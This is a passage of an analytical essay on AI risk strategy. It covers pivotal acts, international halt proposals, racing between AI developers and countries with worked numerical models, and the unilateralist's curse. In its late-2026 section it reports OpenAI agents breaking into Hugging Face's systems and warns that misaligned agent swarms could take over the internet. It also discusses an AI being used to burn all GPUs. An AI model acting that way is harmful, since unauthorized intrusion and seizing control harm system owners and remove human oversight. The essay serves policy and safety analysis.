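Treating a pivotal act as key also requires a strong belief that no other plan will work. The two commenters disagreed sharply about this. Bensinger thought that if humanity is saved, the chance that a pivotal process saves it is only about 2 to 5 percent. The other commenter gave roughly the same odds to deliberately planned pivotal acts. Bensinger proposed that each side keep seriously discussing the other's option in public, so that people would be prepared for more possible outcomes.

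Discussing a pivotal act costs little, but preparing for one could have the effects that Critch describes. Suppose that in a share q of possible worlds only a pivotal act can save people, and a company that prepares for one succeeds in 2 percent of those worlds. In the remaining worlds, a gradual process would give people a 50 percent chance of survival, but fear and racing reduce it to 30 percent if the company prepares for the act. Preparing is then worthwhile only if

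0.02q > 0.20(1 − q)

which means that q must be above about 91 percent. If the company would succeed 20 percent of the time instead of 2, it is enough for q to be above 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone who regards the act as a key is still betting, in this case on there being no other way through the door.

Much of the disagreement about q comes from different expectations of how suddenly AI will become powerful. If one developer gets far ahead in a few months, it may be able to act before anyone can respond, and institutions will have no time for a gradual process. If progress is smoother, several developers will have similar systems, none will be able to overpower the others, and there will be more warning. The first commenter suspected that a general taste for sudden changes influences which arguments people at MIRI find convincing. Bensinger denied this,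 saying he expects a sudden change because he thinks general intelligence is a powerful invention that AI systems didn't yet have in 2022, and that the need for a quick, decisive act follows from that.

### The AI must already be aligned

A team that tried a pivotal act with a misaligned AI might cause the catastrophe it wanted to prevent. As Yudkowsky points out, the team also couldn't practise an act like burning all the GPUs, because people would notice the failed attempts. The AI would have to be safe on the first attempt, at a task unlike anything in its training.

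This makes a high baseline risk a weaker argument for pivotal acts than it seems. Suppose people solve alignment in time in 10 percent of possible futures. In those futures, they survive 40 percent of the time without a pivotal act. In the other 90 percent, they survive only 1 percent of the time. The overall chance of survival is

0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 1% = 4.9%

so the baseline risk is about 95 percent. Now consider a pivotal act that works 20 percent of the time and kills everyone otherwise. Compared with 4.9 percent, it looks about four times as good as the default. But only people who have solved alignment can attempt it, and their chance of survival without it is already 40 percent. For them, the act would cut the chance in half.

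So a pessimist can't use today's baseline risk to justify a pivotal act later. If most of the risk comes from the difficulty of alignment, most of it will be gone by the time anyone has an AI fit for the task. As in the example of easy and hard worlds, a plan has to be judged in the worlds where people can use it.

Yudkowsky would say that 40 percent is far too high. He thinks that without a pivotal act, some other developer would destroy the world within a couple of years, even if the leader had solved alignment. If the chance of survival without the act is 5 percent instead of 40, the act is worth attempting. So the argument depends on what would happen if a careful developer built aligned AI and did not use it to stop the others by force. Critch thinks the developer could share evidence, help with defence and persuade governments, but Yudkowsky thinks these measures would be too slow or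 too weak.

*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* draws a different conclusion from the same reasoning, which is that people who want to reduce the risk should work on regulating hardware and data worldwide. It notes that the AI companies don't seem to be planning pivotal acts, and argues that without one, aligning the first powerful AI does nothing to stop a later developer from building an unaligned one.

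### From pivotal acts to treaties

MIRI itself has moved towards regulation. In 2020, its leaders announced that the main research programme they began in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI (2024) said that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its new aim was an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans. It said that governments not ready for that should at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

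MIRI explained that until recently it had seen much more hope in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of dangerous AI, because the difficulties of an international agreement were so obvious. It changed its mind because it had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and because politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. MIRI still thought policy was "very unlikely to save us", but chose it because every other plan it knew of looked even less likely to work.

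The treaty is also a long shot, but it doesn't require aligned AI, and its failure would probably do less harm than a failed pivotal act. Suppose the default chance of survival is 5 percent, a campaign for a halt has a 5 percent chance of success, and a halt would give people a 90 percent chance of survival. If a failed campaign leaves the default unchanged, the overall chance rises to about 9 percent. A pivotal act that killed everyone when it failed would have to work about 9 percent of the time to match that. On these numbers the treaty's downside is limited, although a botched attempt could leave governments more suspicious of each other.

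*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a May 2025 paper by researchers at MIRI, compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates the risks of each as follows.

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then an international halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as at present | High | High | Medium | Medium |
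| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The US national project is the closest of these scenarios to the old idea of a pivotal act. The US government would race to build advanced AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and take control of AI development around the world. MIRI's researchers now consider this unacceptably dangerous. Among other things, the project would have to keep its lead, avoid a war, prevent a power grab at home and build an AI that it could control.

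The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and they apply to a halt only if it is achieved. The same comparison lists "difficult to implement" as a separate drawback. A fair comparison would multiply each plan's benefits by its chance of being carried out, and a halt would then lose much of its apparent advantage over plans that need fewer people to agree.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues described how a halt could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Many models that were close to the best in 2025 had used slightly more than that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

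The agreement would also restrict some research, because better methods let developers do more with less computing power. The amount needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. After five more years at that rate, a developer would need only 1/243 as much. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary computers would be powerful enough to develop dangerous AI.

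The proposal is clearer than Critch was about how to handle countries that refuse to join. The coalition would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. A treaty therefore still relies on coercion in the end, but governments would use it to enforce public rules that many of them had agreed to, instead of a company using it in secret on its own judgment. Scher and colleagues think the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, so they propose starting with easier steps, such as sharing information, and building up.

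They reject Ngo's 2021 plan, which several AI companies have since adopted in some form. They call relying on AI to solve alignment during a short pause "an irresponsible gamble", because early systems may be unable to solve the problem and systems that are able to may be too dangerous to trust. They once wanted to use a superintelligence to stop everyone else, but now consider it reckless to rely on a much weaker AI to do research. They always thought the danger was high, and have become less hopeful about using AI to escape it.

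In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a different kind of pivotal process, called Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* presents a joint regulatory regime for AI as the plan's central element. The plan would delay superintelligence, make the AI companies more open about their work and spread power among more companies and countries. *First look* (2026) reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that development should take many years, perhaps a decade. Semafor wrote that the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale", because it needs world leaders to put aside politics and personal interest. That is a reasonable objection to any treaty, but a pivotal act also depends on unlikely political conditions. As Yudkowsky admitted, someone would have to protect the team that carried it out.

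### Reviving and redefining the idea

The strict definition soon loosened. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses "pivotal act" for anything that substantially reduces the risk from AI, including safety research or an early warning that convinces people of the danger. These are sensible things to do, but they aren't what Yudkowsky had in mind, and they can be justified without a high baseline risk.

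In a debate in late 2025, one commenter said that MIRI was still working on a pivotal act, in the form of an international ban on dangerous AI. A worldwide ban would be decisive, but it would be a pivotal process in the sense used here, because many governments would have to negotiate and enforce it over many years. Calling it an act hides the main change in MIRI's strategy, from having one team save the world with its own AI to having many governments act together.

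Others would prefer to drop the term. One commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complains that the term pushes people towards heroic actions, when people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways. The term also draws a sharp line between acts that count as pivotal and all others. A long series of small improvements can change the odds as much as one decisive act, but someone searching only for decisive acts will reject each improvement as too small.

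The debate in late 2025 began with Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, which criticizes a plan that MIRI had around 2013 to build a world-changing, benevolent AI. Dai argues that the plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. A small team could never have been confident that it had found every hidden flaw, so the plan was pointless if the team would have been too careful to switch the AI on, and reckless if it would have switched it on anyway. The plan would also have given a few people enormous power without the consent of the rest of the world, which would not have trusted them with it.

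Steven Byrnes, a researcher who replied partly as devil's advocate, said that to reject the plan, Dai would have to show that some alternative was better, not just list the plan's faults. Byrnes said supporters had always known the plan was very bad, but had thought the alternatives were worse. Any other group that built superintelligence would face the same hidden flaws and hold the same dangerous power. Dai's alternative was to slow AI down and use the time to raise human intelligence. Byrnes doubted this would help, because he thought today's brilliant people do more to speed up dangerous AI than to make it safe.

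Another participant defended the later version of the idea, in which a more limited AI carries out a single task. If researchers had a solution, had checked it exhaustively and had found a "sane and moral" way to decide who should control it, this person would want them to go ahead, even with something like burning all the GPUs. Dai asked how a small team could do any of this while working quickly and in secret. Cryptographers have published proofs that a system was secure, let the whole field examine them, and still found out years later that it wasn't. Dai added that if someone did destroy all the chips, everyone would start building new ones the next day.

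A government coalition could spend longer on safety checks and let outsiders take part. But a coalition with that much time and authority could probably also enforce a ban, so it would have less need of a pivotal act. The case for a pivotal act is strongest when there is no time for anything else, and in that situation there is also no time to make sure the AI is safe.

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, one forum user proposed a gentler pivotal act to avoid the problem of people rebuilding the chips. The user argued that stopping people from building new chips would mean suppressing humanity indefinitely. Instead, an aligned superintelligence should harmlessly demonstrate what it can do, explain the danger and how to regulate it, and then switch itself off, leaving people free to decide what to do next. This is much easier to defend morally, but it combines the hardest parts of both approaches,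 because somebody must first build an aligned superintelligence and governments must then agree to a ban in time.

Dai also blames MIRI's plan for encouraging competitors. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg first heard about artificial general intelligence in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes accepts that such talks and introductions probably sped up AI development. But he doubts DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI, because they probably never expected MIRI to build anything powerful.

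## Racing to build it first

Supporters of a pivotal act want a careful developer to stop everyone else. The race-to-win argument asks only that the careful developer get there first. It has four premises:

1. Someone will build dangerous AI whether or not the careful developer does.
2. The careful developer would build it more safely than the rival who would otherwise win.
3. Whoever builds it first can shape what happens next.
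4. Joining the race adds little to the danger.

The developer may be a company or a country, and people often switch between the two. For example, an American company may justify racing against other American companies by arguing that America must not lose to China.

### Who makes the argument

Governments mostly rely on the third premise. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this recommendation alongside President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and both are about national power more than safety.

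Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly for the sake of safety. He thought a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" part of it for extra alignment work at the critical moment, then use its strong position to negotiate an international safety regime.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He helped found Anthropic in the belief that a careful company at the frontier could make the overall risk lower than it would be without it.

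Amodei says his "Race to the Top" works by example, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

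### When racing lowers the risk

Suppose that if a careful company abstains, a rival will build AI with a 70 percent risk of catastrophe. The careful company would run a 40 percent risk. If it races, it has an even chance of winning, but the hurry adds x percentage points to the risk whoever wins. The overall risk is then

0.5 × (40 + x) + 0.5 × (70 + x) = 55 + x

which is below 70 only if x is below 15. More generally, racing helps if

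x < p(R − c)

where p is the careful company's chance of winning, R is the rival's risk and c is the careful company's own.

The benefit of racing depends on how much lower the risk of catastrophe is if the careful company wins than if a rival does. Racing is as good an idea when the rival's risk is 95 percent and the careful company's is 65 as when they are 70 and 40, so a high baseline doesn't by itself strengthen the case. In practice it probably weakens the case, because the careful company needs alignment to work too. If the risks are 95 and 90 percent, a careful company with an even chance of winning can lower the overall risk by at most 2.5 points.

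The limit of 15 points also depends on the other premises.

| Change to the example | Racing helps only if x is below |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| The careful company has a one in three chance of winning | 10 |
| The careful company's own risk is 60 percent | 5 |
| Its good example cuts the rival's risk by 10 points if the rival wins | 20 |
| Half the time, a careful winner can't stop the rival from building its own AI later | 5.5 |
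| A careful winner can never stop the rival | Racing never helps |
| Abstaining has a 30 percent chance of leading to an agreement that cuts the risk to 10 percent | Racing never helps |

If a careful winner can never stop the rival, people have to survive both the careful company's AI and the rival's. Racing leaves them worse off than if only the rival had built one, even if x is zero. So the race-to-win argument requires more than a more careful winner. The winner must also be able to carry out something like a pivotal act, or at least have enough influence to bring about a treaty.

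The last row concerns the first premise. If abstaining might lead to an agreement, the risk of abstaining is 52 percent rather than 70, which is lower than the risk of racing, still at least 55 percent. A racer who treats the rival's behaviour as fixed can easily miss this difference. The row also assumes that racing would destroy the chance of an agreement, which a racer would dispute.

### What racing adds to the danger

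*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model of teams competing to build advanced AI, in which the more care a team takes, the slower it goes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, summarises the result as a race to the bottom, in which competition leads teams to skimp on safety. The temptation is strongest when the teams are nearly level, and it grows with the advantage of winning. Teams also take more risks when they know too much about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind can see that dropping one more precaution might decide the race.

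*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of three equally capable companies that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them have at stake. The model starts from the AI Futures Project's 75 percent scenario.

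When the three companies race, each puts half of its computing power into capability research and finishes the scenario in 18 months. If one rule binds all three and serves their joint interest, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6 percent. If the rule can delay progress by at most 12 months, the risk is 47 percent.

The companies go so much faster on their own because each counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates for the group, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. In the 75 percent case, the monthly chances of catastrophe add up to about 1.39 over the whole period. Under the common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it lowers this total by at least 0.0025. A racing company accepts it only if the month lowers the total by at least 0.083, 33 times as much. The prize accounts for 0.075 of that 0.083.

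These figures allow a rough check on the fourth premise. If one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two also slow down somewhat, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That company's racing therefore adds 18 points. Since it has a one in three chance of winning, it would have to be 54 points safer than its rivals to justify that increase. Their risk without it is 57 percent, so it would have to start from a risk of about 3 percent. Adding a third company to a race between two is no better, since it raises the risk from 53 to 75 percent.

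The check is rough because in Gan's model the danger comes from all three companies, whoever wins, and none is more careful than the others. The results also depend heavily on the inputs. Gan chose the strength of the competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model isn't evidence that real companies are that competitive. With a starting risk of 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent, and racing adds 21 points instead of 69. Still, both cases suggest that racing could easily add more than the 15 points allowed in the example.

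Racing can also offset some of the benefit of safety improvements. Suppose safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If the companies kept the same pace, the risk in Gan's model would fall from 75 to 63 percent, but they speed up in response, so it falls only to 66 percent. Even if every company uses 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the risk when they race is about 54 percent.

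When countries race, x must also include the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. It could also make a country fear that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a superintelligence that still seemed like science fiction, but think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives the two superpowers another reason to fight over it.

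In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time may be a long period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when governments can only guess what their rivals have. A faster and more open race would shorten that period and so might reduce the danger. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that fierce competition already makes companies cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps's argument also needs the race to be open as well as fast, which is hard to achieve because competitors have good reasons to keep secrets.

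### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think a race is unavoidable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the superpowers are instead in a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other will.

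The two games can differ by a single number. Here are one country's payoffs, on an arbitrary scale:

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 3 | 0 |
| This country races | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in a trust dilemma | 1 |

If the payoff in the lower left corner is 4, racing is always better. If it is 2, a country should pause when it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pause too. Katzke and Futerman think racing alone is worse than pausing together, because a race to superintelligence makes war and loss of control more likely, and the winner would suffer from both.

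Roussel and colleagues work out when each kind of game arises. In their model, two states either race or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The model produces four situations, depending on how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad losing control of the AI would be, and how sure the states are of what it takes to build superintelligence.

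| Situation | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Both think losing control would be so bad that racing isn't worth it |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each would pause if it could count on the other |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader fears catastrophe, while the laggard fears it less and sees a chance to overtake |
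| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the rival's victory more than catastrophe, typically when they are nearly level |

A simplified calculation shows why the cost of losing control matters so much. Let a safe win be worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. If both states pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, suppose it wins for certain unless there is a catastrophe. At a 15 percent risk, racing is worth

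0.85 − 0.15C

which is less than 0.5 if C is above about 2.3. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks a catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. If the loser still gets 0.3, because it shares some of the benefits, C need only be above about 1.3. And if the risk of racing is 40 percent instead of 15, then even with nothing for the loser, C need only be above 0.25.

Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a mutual pause are still fairly limited but becoming more common, because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers and polls of the public, which are weak evidence of the views of the few officials who would decide. The model also gives each state only two choices, so it leaves out slowing down a little and seeing whether the other side follows.

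### Why a high shared risk weakens the case

In these models, winning is worth less if every racer faces about the same high risk of catastrophe. This weakens the argument that a high chance of catastrophe is a reason to race.

Suppose two countries agree that whoever builds superintelligence will run a risk d. Surviving in second place is worth half as much as surviving in first. A country that abstains will come second. If it races, it has an even chance of coming first, but it adds x to the risk. Abstaining is worth 0.5(1 − d), while racing is worth 0.75(1 − d − x), so racing is better only if

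x < (1 − d)/3

At a shared risk of 10 percent, the country can justify adding up to 30 percentage points of risk by racing. At 70 percent it can justify adding 10, and at 90 percent only about 3. A high baseline makes racing harder to justify because there is less to win as well as less to lose. In the general argument for gambling, a high baseline has the opposite effect because there is less to lose.

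Other models also find that higher risk makes racing harder to sustain. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) studied two firms that face a shared risk of disaster. According to Gan's summary, the firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. In Gan's own model, the companies race at a 75 percent risk, but only because Gan assumes that the pull of the prize is seven or eight times as strong as it would need to be for them to race at 25 percent.

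The exception is a country that thinks coming second is as bad as extinction. Abstaining is worth nothing to such a country, so on that view it should race at any risk short of certain death. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about this from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials who think this way would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

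This is the same reasoning as Fred Smith's "what difference does it make?", with defeat in place of bankruptcy. It may be sincere, but most people would probably rather live in a world led by a rival than have everyone die. The case Aschenbrenner and Amodei worry about, permanent rule by a cruel dictatorship, is harder.

### The racer's replies

A shared risk restrains only developers who believe in it. If a rival puts the risk at 2 percent, it will race anyway, and the careful developer's restraint may only let the rival win. Roussel and colleagues model this as the subversion case. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

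How well this reply works depends on who the rival is. For most American racers it is China, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, because they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that much of the talk about a Chinese threat comes from American technology companies, which have an interest in it. Roussel and colleagues mention contrary evidence from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which points to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. If China isn't yet committed, American racing could persuade it to commit. And if the problem is that rivals underestimate the risk, showing them the evidence may do more good than trying to beat them.

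Racers also say that nobody could check an agreement to slow down. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume with Kreps and Brundage, explain that civilian and military AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would need to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run.

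A second model, from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), suggests that an agreement could work for a while. In the model, a follower is six months behind a leading country and at first gets about 81 percent of its progress by picking up what the leader has learned. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to pick up as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

If both countries agree to pause, their computing power still grows, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarted its research would progress. After 24 months of pause, a cheating follower could catch up in 5.7 months. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the countries need, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement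 lasts about 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the countries can't sustain one.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, which in this model would require much cheaper monitoring or faster responses to cheating. Gan assumed the countries' payoffs, so the exact dates mean little. But the model does show that for the racer's objection to hold, an agreement would have to fail so soon that the extra time wasn't worth having, not just fail eventually. Nineteen months is longer than most estimates of America's lead over China.

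Aschenbrenner's reply, that a leader can use its lead to work on safety, is probably the best argument for racing. Gan's figures give it some support. If a follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap, the leader has more time than the gap suggests. In the model of competing companies, a rule that makes good use of a 12-month delay cuts the risk from 75 to 47 percent.

But no single company controls its country's lead. Gan finds that if one of three companies cuts its capability research from 50 to 10 percent of its computing power, the risk falls only from 75 to 68 percent. If all three do, it falls to 52 percent. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if the one in front slowed down, the others would overtake it long before China caught up. A government could make them all slow down, but it would have to want to. Rendall and colleagues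 object that Aschenbrenner assumed it would, while the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. They also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

A lead is useful for safety only if the leading developer uses it to slow down, and the habits that win a race make that harder. A developer who has spent years arguing that second place would be a disaster will find it hard to announce a slowdown.

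### Slowing down in late 2026

In September 2026 the leading AI developers began to say publicly that they should slow down. Amodei (2026) argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face's systems. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic countries coordinate on limits to the pace of development, and that they then seek whatever agreement is possible with authoritarian governments.

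Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that same day. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had objected two days earlier. This looks more like a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma, because each company seems willing to slow down if the others do. But agreeing is easy until a company has to give something up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

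At the end of that month, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed or set penalties. In Gan's model, such an accord could make each company somewhat safer, but it wouldn't slow the race, because each would still gain as much as before by going faster.

Anthropic went further on its own. On November 30, it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

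The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic loses six weeks on one model but can keep improving its methods and using its existing models for research.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests both in the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. None of these measures comes close to providing the extra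 year or two that Amodei, in his September essay, said could greatly reduce the risk.

The short delay is therefore weak evidence of whether a leading company would give up first place for safety, since Anthropic probably hasn't had to. But it does show that a company in a close race can take a visible step without waiting for its rivals. That matters in a trust dilemma, where each side is looking for evidence about what the others will do.

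Slowing down alone is also risky. In Gan's model of two countries, this kind of waiting period lowers the danger from the leader's own AI but raises the overall danger to the world if the follower keeps racing. Most of the delay comes late in development, when the follower can catch up and have very capable AI of its own.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development, and Lotz reports that the company echoed the calls for guardrails. An agreed limit that bound all the companies would be closer to Gan's common rule than anything one company can do alone. But Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

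Cooperation between the United States and China is at an earlier stage. Amodei praised the White House for taking steps to set up an AI incident hotline with China and for encouraging further cooperation. A hotline could help prevent a war over a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't limit how fast anyone builds AI.

Lifland and the AI Futures Project are much more pessimistic than Amodei but still leave some room for racing. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. They would have it resume research only if that fails and China's leaders seem determined to build superintelligence regardless. Even then, they would want it to proceed "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while trying to slow China down too.

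## Acting alone

A company that delays its own model needs nobody's permission and risks mostly its own lead. But the argument for gambling can also support acting alone in ways that endanger everyone else. Its fifth premise is that people who see how bad the odds are may act on that knowledge. However, when many well-meaning people judge the same risky plan, those who go ahead will tend to be those who overestimated its value.

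### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when any member of a group can take an action that affects the whole group. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead, cooling the whole planet.

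In their model, the action has a true value V, which is positive if the action helps overall and negative if it does harm. Nobody knows V. Each of N actors makes an estimate, which equals V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that any particular actor goes ahead is

p = 1 − Φ(−V)

and the chance that at least one of them does is

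P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose V is −1, so the action is a bad idea. A single actor takes it only if their error is greater than 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50 percent. With ten it is 82 percent, and with twenty, 97 percent.

Everyone in the model means well, and each person is as likely to guess too low as too high. But the most optimistic member decides for the whole group, and the highest of ten guesses is usually too high. Auction winners tend to overpay for the same reason.

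If enough people are able to take a terrible action, one of them probably will. If V is −3, only about one person in 740 would misjudge the action badly enough to take it, but if a thousand people are able to take it, the chance that at least one does is 74 percent.

Disagreement about the baseline risk can produce the same effect. The plan in an earlier example, which rescues 10 percent of doomed worlds and ruins half of the safe ones, breaks even at a baseline of about 83 percent. Suppose the true baseline is 75 percent, and people's estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of about 8 points, the same as the gap between the true baseline and the break-even point. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of thinking the plan worthwhile. If any one of ten people could carry it out, there would be an 82 percent chance that at least one of them would want to, even though it would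 lower everyone's chance of survival.

The model assumes the errors are independent, but people who read the same forums and have worked at the same companies probably share some of their mistakes. If half the variance in each person's error comes from something all ten have in common, the chance that at least one acts falls from 82 percent to about 54 percent. That is still more than three times the chance for one person. Shared mistakes also make agreement less reassuring, because the whole group can be wrong together.

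### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should reduce their chance of doing so by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest several ways to do this.

The simplest option is to share evidence and reasoning with the other people who could act. This can be slow, and people may still disagree afterward. Sometimes the dispute is about whether to share the information at all. In another of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV, and most of them think the work is too dangerous to publish, but they can't consult the world about that without publishing it.

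People can also correct for the curse privately by asking, before they act, what the action is probably worth given that everyone else who could take it has decided not to. Suppose the true values of such actions also follow a bell curve, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If two people could act, the best rule is for each to go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the estimate should be above 1. This stricter rule cuts the chance that any of the four takes the bad action with a value of −1 from about 50 percent to 9 percent. A good action with a value of 1 still goes ahead 94 percent of the time.

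*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people often treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in all lone action, when someone who allows for their own fallibility largely escapes it. That is right in principle, but a person who has decided that everyone else is blind to the danger will probably see others' refusal to act as more proof of blindness, and so won't correct for their own fallibility. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that people can calculate this correction reliably in real cases.

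They therefore suggest that people keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could follow existing laws or hold a vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would help, because it would stop the most optimistic person from deciding every time. Here are the results for five people under different rules, when a harmful action is worth −1 and a helpful one is worth 1.

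| Rule | Chance that the harmful action goes ahead | Chance that the helpful action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | Over 99% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Anyone may veto | Under 1% | 42% |

The last row shows the reverse of the curse. When everyone has to agree, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group usually loses a good plan. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution. A worldwide halt to AI development has the same weakness, since one capable country could spoil it by refusing to join. Anyone worried about the curse should therefore also worry that a single party will refuse a good plan, not only that one will gamble alone.

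Holding a vote also requires deciding who can take part. If only those able to take an action can vote on it, the result may favour taking it, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. A vote among the leading AI companies would leave out people who chose not to build advanced AI because they considered it too dangerous.

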